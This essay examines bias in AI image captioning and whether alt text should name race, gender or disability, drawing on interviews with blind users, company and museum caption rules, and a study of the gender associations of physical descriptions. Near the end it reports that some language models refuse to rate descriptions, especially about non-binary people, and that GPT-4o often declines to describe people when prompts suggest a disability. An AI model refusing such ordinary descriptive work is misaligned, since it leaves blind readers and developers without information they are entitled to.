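| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.57 | 17.67 | 3.36 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o | 26.29 | 21.19 | 6.88 | 1.47 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.64 | 23.70 | 11.64 | 1.43 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 28.41 | 27.84 | 2.35 | 1.05 |
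| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.03 | 26.49 | 2.85 | 1.36 |

With two groups, a score of 14.53 corresponds to a split of about 57 to 43, and 48.03 to about 74 to 26. For jobs alone, InternVL3.5-14B scored 71.67, or roughly 86 to 14. GPT-4o's stories included mechanics more often for male users and nurses more often for female users. Across gender and race, the four commercial models averaged 18.99 on stories, and the open models averaged 29.29.

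A fair model would probably score above zero. A job that appears in only one story belongs to one group, so it scores 100. A job that appears in two stories would, by chance alone, score 100 half the time and 0 the other half. Unless the researchers excluded rare jobs, a model with more varied characters will score higher even if the photographs don't affect its stories. Shuffling the users' photographs between the groups and recalculating would show how much of each score is due to chance.

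#### Treatment of users or descriptions of people?

The user-photo test doesn't measure captioning, so a model's score on it may not match the bias in its captions. A model could write the same stories for every user and still describe women in photographs by their looks. Even within the study, bias on one task was at most weakly correlated with bias on another, with correlations between the three tasks ranging from −0.11 to 0.21. InternVL3.5-14B, for example, had the highest gender score for stories but one of the lower ones for explanations.

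The model may also get little more from the photograph than the user's gender. When the researchers gave a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same task with a line such as "Hi! I'm a woman", it scored 21.43, compared with 27.32 for the related vision-language model with photographs. Much of the bias in the stories evidently arises without a picture. The two models also had different training, so the remaining difference of about six points can't be attributed to the photographs alone.

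Hirota and colleagues argue that ordinary captioning prompts are a poor alternative because, although models rarely refuse "Describe this image in detail", the objects and backgrounds differ between groups. To show that their own story-based method is less sensitive to these differences, they switched from face photographs to COCO scenes and found that the vocabulary of descriptions changed far more than the vocabulary of stories. However, this is hardly a fault in the descriptions, since captions should change with the scene.

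The better way to test captions is to keep the plain prompt and control the pictures. The edited photographs from *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* would suit this test if researchers checked the faces for make-up and beards added by the editing.

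## Whether a caption should state race, gender or disability

A captioning system could treat all groups alike by naming everyone's race or by naming nobody's. Equal treatment therefore doesn't settle which words belong in a caption, and people who agree about the evidence of bias still disagree about that. The dispute mostly concerns alt text, since its readers often can't look at the picture for themselves. Four reasonable claims conflict:

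1. A photograph shows how people look, and looks don't establish gender, race or disability. A system that names identities will get some of them wrong.
2. Blind readers can't check a wrong label, and they may embarrass themselves or someone else by repeating it.
3. Sighted people see skin, hair, clothes and wheelchairs and draw their own conclusions. A caption that omits all of these gives blind readers less than everyone else gets.
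4. Omission can hide a group. If captions never mention race, a blind reader may not learn that the woman leading a march is Black. Wang and colleagues count this kind of erasing among their five types of harm.

Captions that leave out race, gender and disability avoid wrong labels, but they may give people who can't see the image less than equal access. How much a caption should say depends largely on whether equal access means access to the visible evidence or to the impression a sighted viewer would form. A description of hair and clothes may be enough to convey the evidence, but a caption that conveys the impression has to state it even when it is wrong.

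### Four rules for one photograph

*It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) discusses a photograph of someone walking down a street with a cane. The person is Black, disabled and non-binary, and prefers to be described in those words. The captions below adapt this example to illustrate four possible rules.

| Rule | Caption |
|---|---|
| Always name the identity | "A Black, disabled, non-binary person walks down a street with a cane." |
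| Name it only if the describer knows it and it matters | The same caption beside an interview about disability, but "Leila walks down a street" in a post for friends |
| Describe visible features | "A person with darker skin and a short mohawk walks down a street with a cane." |
| Say "person" | "A person walks down a street." |

Naming the identity is brief and clear, and some people find it respectful. A few of the non-binary and transgender people Bennett and colleagues interviewed wanted describers to assume their gender correctly. But nothing in the photograph shows that Leila is non-binary. A system with only the picture would probably write "man" or "woman", so under a rule of always naming identity, captions would in practice state only the identities that people think they can see.

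Stating a person's identity only when it is known, and in the person's own words, avoids guesses but requires information from outside the picture, such as a social media profile or the article around the image. Deciding when identity matters is hard to automate. A system that learned this from COCO's captions would mention race far more often for Black people than for white people, as the caption writers did.

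Captions can describe visible features even when the person is a stranger, and readers can draw their own conclusions about race, gender or disability. But this makes captions longer, and someone still has to choose which features to mention.

The word "person" can't misgender anyone, but it gives blind readers the least information. It also isn't entirely neutral, because readers may fill in the missing details themselves. Six of the interviewees sometimes described their own appearance to an audience, partly because they felt people assume everyone is white, nondisabled and cisgender (having the gender assigned at birth) unless told otherwise.

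### What blind members of minority groups want

Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 adults who use screen readers for most of their computing. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, 11 were not cisgender, and three were in both groups. The dispute affects them both as people who rely on image descriptions and as members of groups that others often describe wrongly.

Nineteen people knew that someone had got their race or gender wrong, and 13 said this had significantly hurt them. Those 13 included nine of the 11 people who weren't cisgender but only four of the 17 people of colour. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that the same rule may not suit both gender and race.

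The interviewees wanted to know more about other people's appearance than they usually revealed about their own. Of the 22 who posted photographs at least once a month, 21 included descriptions. Twenty regularly described what they were doing, and 17 mentioned a white cane, guide dog or other access technology. Only three regularly mentioned their race, gender and disabilities, though not every time. Most of the others thought their friends already knew what they looked like. Sixteen said they would consider describing their appearance if the picture accompanied a talk about their race, gender or disability.

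They most wanted to know how other people looked when a conversation was about identity, a situation 19 of them raised. One Black deafblind man hadn't known that an activist he was arguing with online was a woman until she told him he was talking to a woman in a typically male way. Others wanted to find people like themselves in a new group, or to learn who appears in films and advertisements. One woman with wavy, frizzy hair distrusted hair products when the models didn't have hair like hers.

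Several interviewees didn't want every caption to describe appearance. A sighted person may look at a photograph without paying attention to skin colour, but a caption that mentions it makes every reader notice it. Some also worried that such captions could encourage prejudice among blind people or pressure minorities to disclose more than they wished.

The interviewees wanted a description to use the person's own words when the describer knows the person or can ask. When the describer can't find out, 24 of the 25 preferred concrete details, such as skin tone, hairstyle, clothing or a cane, over identity labels.

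Almost everyone agreed on this, but there were reservations. Two people thought sighted describers should share their assumptions about identity with blind readers. Some worried that describing skin as "light" or "dark" could encourage colourism, or prejudice based on skin shade. One asked what "medium skin tone" would mean to someone who can't perceive colour.

People disagreed much more about letting AI describe features that may indicate race, gender or disability. Six favoured releasing such descriptions and improving them over time. Nine wanted companies to solve certain problems first, and ten doubted that the technology was appropriate at all, given existing discrimination. One interviewee is neither a man nor a woman, but Microsoft's Seeing AI, an app that describes pictures aloud, had once called them a 35-year-old woman and another time a 50-year-old man.

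Bennett and colleagues recruited mainly through leaders of activist groups, and they acknowledge that their participants were probably more comfortable discussing identity, and better informed about AI bias, than most screen reader users. The figure of 24 out of 25 therefore can't be generalized to all blind people. Many answers were about hypothetical captions. The automatic descriptions participants knew at the time were short and often wrong, so their distrust of AI might be weaker now that models describe pictures in detail, although better descriptions wouldn't resolve objections to classifying people by appearance.

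### How the setting changes what readers want

A reader's interest in race or gender also depends on where the picture appears. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, interviewed 28 people who are blind or have low vision about pictures in seven settings: news, social media, online shops, employers' websites, dating sites, office documents and electronic publications. The title comes from a participant's complaint that Facebook had described a picture only as containing a person, shoes and trees.

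Participants wanted gender in five of the seven settings, and race or diversity also in five. They wanted eye colour, hair colour and tattoos in only one. A detail counted if at least one person asked for it, so these figures don't show how many people wanted each detail.

The reasons varied with the setting. One participant wanted news captions to mention race as a check on racial profiling by the media. Another wanted to know whether the board members on an employer's website were all white men. For dating sites, participants asked about hair, body type and sometimes race or skin tone, though none had ever used such a site. They were less keen on other people's opinions, and one didn't want a third party to decide who was handsome.

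Participants disagreed about race in particular. Some thought a caption should mention race when the story concerns social justice or culture. Others wanted it mentioned every time, because sighted people can see it. A third group doubted that anyone could judge race accurately from a picture. More accurate models might partly satisfy the third group, but they wouldn't settle the disagreement between the first two, which is about what readers should be told.

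In its account of the study, Microsoft Research explains that readers may want different details about the same photograph, such as the location in a news story or more about the person on a dating site. *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions* (Stangl, Verma and colleagues, 2021) also drew on interviews with 28 people and considered the reader's goal as well as the setting. For example, one person may look at a news photograph to follow the story, and another to find out who attended.

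These findings favour stating race, gender or disability only when it matters, but a system can't determine that from the picture alone, which is all the captioning systems of 2020 received. A vision-language model can also use the surrounding article and the reader's question, so this rule is more practical now than when Stangl and colleagues did their interviews.

### Facebook's rules and museums' rules

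Companies had to choose rules before researchers had settled whether captions should state race, gender or disability. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) examines the rules for Facebook's automatic alt text, which the company introduced in 2016. Facebook doesn't publish its full rules, so the researchers reconstructed them from company statements, a research paper by Facebook staff and press coverage. They did not test the captions themselves.

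Facebook had 30 people look through 200,000 photographs and pick three to ten prominent things in each. It took the 200 most frequent choices and removed 103, including all words for gender. It also removed "young" and "happy" as too dependent on context, but kept "baby", "child", "smiling", "beard" and "jewelry". A reader could therefore still guess a person's gender when a caption mentioned a beard.

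The system then mentioned something only if it was at least about 80% confident, or as much as 98% for a few sensitive subjects. A company representative told the press that race would require much higher confidence than usual, which implies that captions could in principle mention it. In January 2021 Facebook announced an expansion to 1,200 concepts but didn't say whether the rules on race and gender had changed.

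The company said it set high thresholds because blind users can't see when a label is wrong and might make an inappropriate comment as a result. It tried attaching a confidence level to every label, but users found this cumbersome, so it began each description with "Image may contain" instead. Many blind users found the descriptions too sparse. When an artist ran famous photographs through the system, it described a photograph of President Kennedy's car in Dallas, moments before his assassination, as "Ten people, car".

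#### Three separate doubts

Hanley and colleagues raise three doubts about stating a person's race, gender or disability in a caption. The system may misread the picture, the category may lack fixed boundaries or not be visible, and the detail may be irrelevant or intrusive even if it is true. They argue that a confidence threshold addresses only the first doubt.

A threshold of 98% limits misreadings if the system's confidence is accurate, but it can still allow many errors. People were uploading about 350 million pictures to Facebook each day. If the system had named a gender in 1% of them and been wrong 2% of the time, it would have made 70,000 errors a day. The confidence figure also refers to the labels used in training. If those labels came from onlookers, the figure measures confidence in what an onlooker would say, not in how the person identifies.

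Mentioning a wheelchair raises fewer doubts than stating race or gender, because a system can recognise a wheelchair reliably and people agree on what it is. But the wheelchair may have nothing to do with why someone posted the picture, and mentioning it may draw undue attention to disability. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant, told an interviewer that a wheelchair is critical information in some contexts and of no interest in others. Naming the wheelchair has an advantage over writing "a disabled person" because it states only what is visible, though neither wording helps with disabilities that nobody can see.

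#### Museums

Bahram also advised two museums whose guidelines Hanley and colleagues compared with Facebook's rules. At the Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago, writers use "person" unless gender is "clearly evident and verifiable". The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York allows gendered words where gender is "clearly performed and/or verifiable". The "or" lets Cooper Hewitt's writers name a gender from appearance alone.

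Both museums prefer describing skin tone to stating race, unless the writer knows more. Cooper Hewitt suggests the terms used for emoji, from light to dark, and nearly all its examples of people mention skin tone. This consistency matters because captions that described only dark skin would repeat the unequal mention of race in different words.

Cooper Hewitt's rules also cover people the writer can name. In one example, a portrait description names Michelle Obama and still mentions her skin tone, since a reader may know who she is but not how the artist painted her.

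Museum writers can research a picture and revise what they write. A company can't do that by hand for hundreds of millions of pictures a day, whereas the Chicago museum's collection has about 2,500 works. But the objection to classifying people by appearance applies to human writers too, and Hanley and colleagues point out that museum staff can impose an identity on someone just as software can.

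### Google and Microsoft withdraw gender labels

In February 2020 Google's Cloud Vision service stopped tagging people as "man" or "woman". Google told developers by email, according to The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020). A spokesperson told VentureBeat that gender "cannot be inferred by appearance" and that the service would use labels such as "person" instead.

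Removing gender tags prevents Google's Cloud Vision from directly misgendering anyone, but the remaining tags aren't neutral. In the audit by Schwemmer and colleagues, Cloud Vision gave the "hairstyle" tag mostly to women, so a reader who knew this could guess a person's gender from that tag. Removing gender is also easier in a tagger than in a captioning system, which can reveal it through words such as "his", "waitress" or "bride".

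Hanley and colleagues noted that Amazon's Rekognition service still classified faces as male or female as of April 2021. In June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers its face service's estimates of gender, age, emotion, hair and make-up, and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's new AI standard required the change.

Microsoft made an exception for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, keeping these abilities because it thought they could be valuable to people with disabilities in controlled settings. Facebook, however, had left gender out of captions for the same readers because it considered gender too complex and personal to judge from a photograph.

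Both companies had reasonable arguments. Blind people have more to gain from a description than sighted customers do, but a photograph can't establish someone's gender, and a blind reader is less able to spot a wrong guess. Bennett and colleagues had already published complaints about Seeing AI's guesses when Microsoft announced the exception. Those complaints suggest that the feature should have been optional and needed an answer other than "man" or "woman". They don't show that Microsoft should have removed it for everyone, since some users wanted any information they could get.

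### Are visible features neutral?

Describing a person's features appeals to people on both sides because it gives the reader evidence without asserting an identity. Hanley and colleagues add that a reader's guess is private, while the person in the picture and many others may see a company's label.

They also see problems with it. Sighted people rely on many small cues that they couldn't fully list, whereas a caption mentions only a few obvious ones. A reader told only that a person is wearing red nail polish may give the polish too much weight. Details can also change each other's meaning, so "long hair" may suggest something different beside "guitar". Even the idea of a visible feature isn't wholly neutral, because people learn to notice those their society uses to tell groups apart.

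#### How the GAPA study tested this

In September 2026, Wan and colleagues published GAPA (Gender Associations of Physical Attributes), a dataset of ratings of 316 physical descriptions that directly tests whether such descriptions are neutral. Language models supplied 170 of the phrases, people wrote 50, and the other 96 came from six novels.

The 304 US raters, aged 18 to 77, answered questions such as "How likely is it for someone to say that a woman has long hair?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Each rater saw a given phrase with only one of "woman", "man" or "non-binary person", which prevented direct comparisons and made it harder to guess what the study was about. The questions asked what other people would say, so raters could report a stereotype without endorsing it.

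This produced 14,706 ratings, or about 16 for each combination of phrase and gender. About 167 phrases (53%) had a significantly stronger link with one gender. Chance alone would produce about 16 such results at the researchers' significance threshold, so the overall finding is secure even if some individual phrases are false positives.

Most phrases scored highest for women and lowest for men, or the reverse, and the difference was significant in 68% to 73% of these cases. Phrases that scored highest for non-binary people were the rarest and seldom showed a significant difference. A caption that describes features may therefore lead readers to think of a man or a woman but rarely of a non-binary person, even when the picture shows one.

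Among phrases that people had written themselves, a high score for women usually went with a low score for men (a correlation of −0.61), while among phrases from novels the correlation was weakly positive (0.27). The self-written phrases were meant to represent common vocabulary, so they are probably closer to what a caption would contain. If so, ordinary descriptions may suggest gender more strongly than the phrases in the list as a whole. The phrases from novels also received only about eight ratings per gender, which made real differences harder to detect.

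#### From a rating to a reader's guess

The ratings don't directly show what a reader would conclude. Raters judged how likely people are to use a phrase about a woman, while a reader has the phrase and has to guess the gender. Bayes' rule connects the two:

odds of a woman after reading the phrase = odds before × (how often people say it of women / how often they say it of men)

How strongly a phrase such as "a person with long hair" suggests a woman depends on what else the caption says. Suppose people mention long hair four times as often when describing women as when describing men. For a reader who starts with even odds, the phrase should raise the chance that the person is a woman to 80%. If the caption also mentions that the person is a firefighter, and the reader knows that only about 5% of firefighters are women, the phrase raises the chance only to about 17%.

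GAPA tested phrases without pictures or surrounding sentences, so it can't show how often readers of real captions infer a gender, or how confident they are. The results may also differ outside the United States. In a better test, blind readers would read complete captions and say what they pictured, with "I don't know" as an option.

#### What follows for captions

The study refutes the claim that describing the body automatically avoids gender. The gender associations of physical features are a fault only if the description is meant to keep readers from thinking about gender. Many of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed wanted clues comparable to those sighted people receive, and a description that conveyed nothing about gender would not provide them. Cooper Hewitt's guidelines already acknowledge that physical features tend to suggest masculinity or femininity.

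A caption's purpose should decide its wording. If a person's gender is irrelevant, "a person crosses the road" is better than a description of their waist and jawline. If appearance matters but the describer doesn't know the person's gender, the caption can describe hair and clothes without presenting a guess about gender as fact. If the person has publicly stated their gender and it matters to the story, naming it is clearer than hinting at it.

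A system also needs to apply the same standard to everyone. If it describes women's hair but men's actions, replacing "woman" with "person" will not correct the unequal attention to appearance.

Wan and colleagues put the same questions to 16 language models and found that the models don't fully share people's associations. The models' ratings covered a narrower range than people's and matched them less well on phrases associated with men. Some models, especially commercial ones and those trained to follow instructions, also declined to answer, most often when the question concerned non-binary people. A developer who asks such a model whether a caption sounds neutral may therefore get a misleading answer.

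### Letting people choose

Part of the conflict comes from giving everyone the same caption. Of the 25 people Bennett and colleagues interviewed, 24 thought AI descriptions could be ethical only if people could control how the system described them and could opt in or out. Suggestions included taking pronouns from a social media profile and letting screen reader users adjust the amount of detail. People who hadn't come out publicly would also need to control who could read which description.

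Some participants in the 2020 study by Stangl and colleagues wanted to request descriptions as needed. Facebook began letting users expand its alt text in 2021. Vision-language models make requesting detail easier, since a reader can start with a short caption and then ask about clothing or skin tone. But this helps only if the model answers, and GPT-4o often declined to describe people when Panda and colleagues' prompts suggested a disability.

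Face recognition offers another way to describe people in their own words. A system that recognizes someone who has agreed to be identified can give their name and any details they have chosen to share. By early 2021, Facebook's alt text included the names of people who had opted in. Hanley and colleagues warn that this approach could push people into accepting face recognition to avoid being described wrongly. A name is also of little use to a reader who doesn't know the person.

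Letting people choose how they are described is hardest in public places. Hanley and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which blind people wanted to recognise acquaintances and learn about the appearance and demographics of others nearby. Someone who uploads a portrait can supply a description, but a passer-by in front of a phone camera or smart glasses cannot. The system then has only appearance to go on, and a caption such as "a person with short grey hair and a white cane" gives the user useful detail without specifying the stranger's gender.
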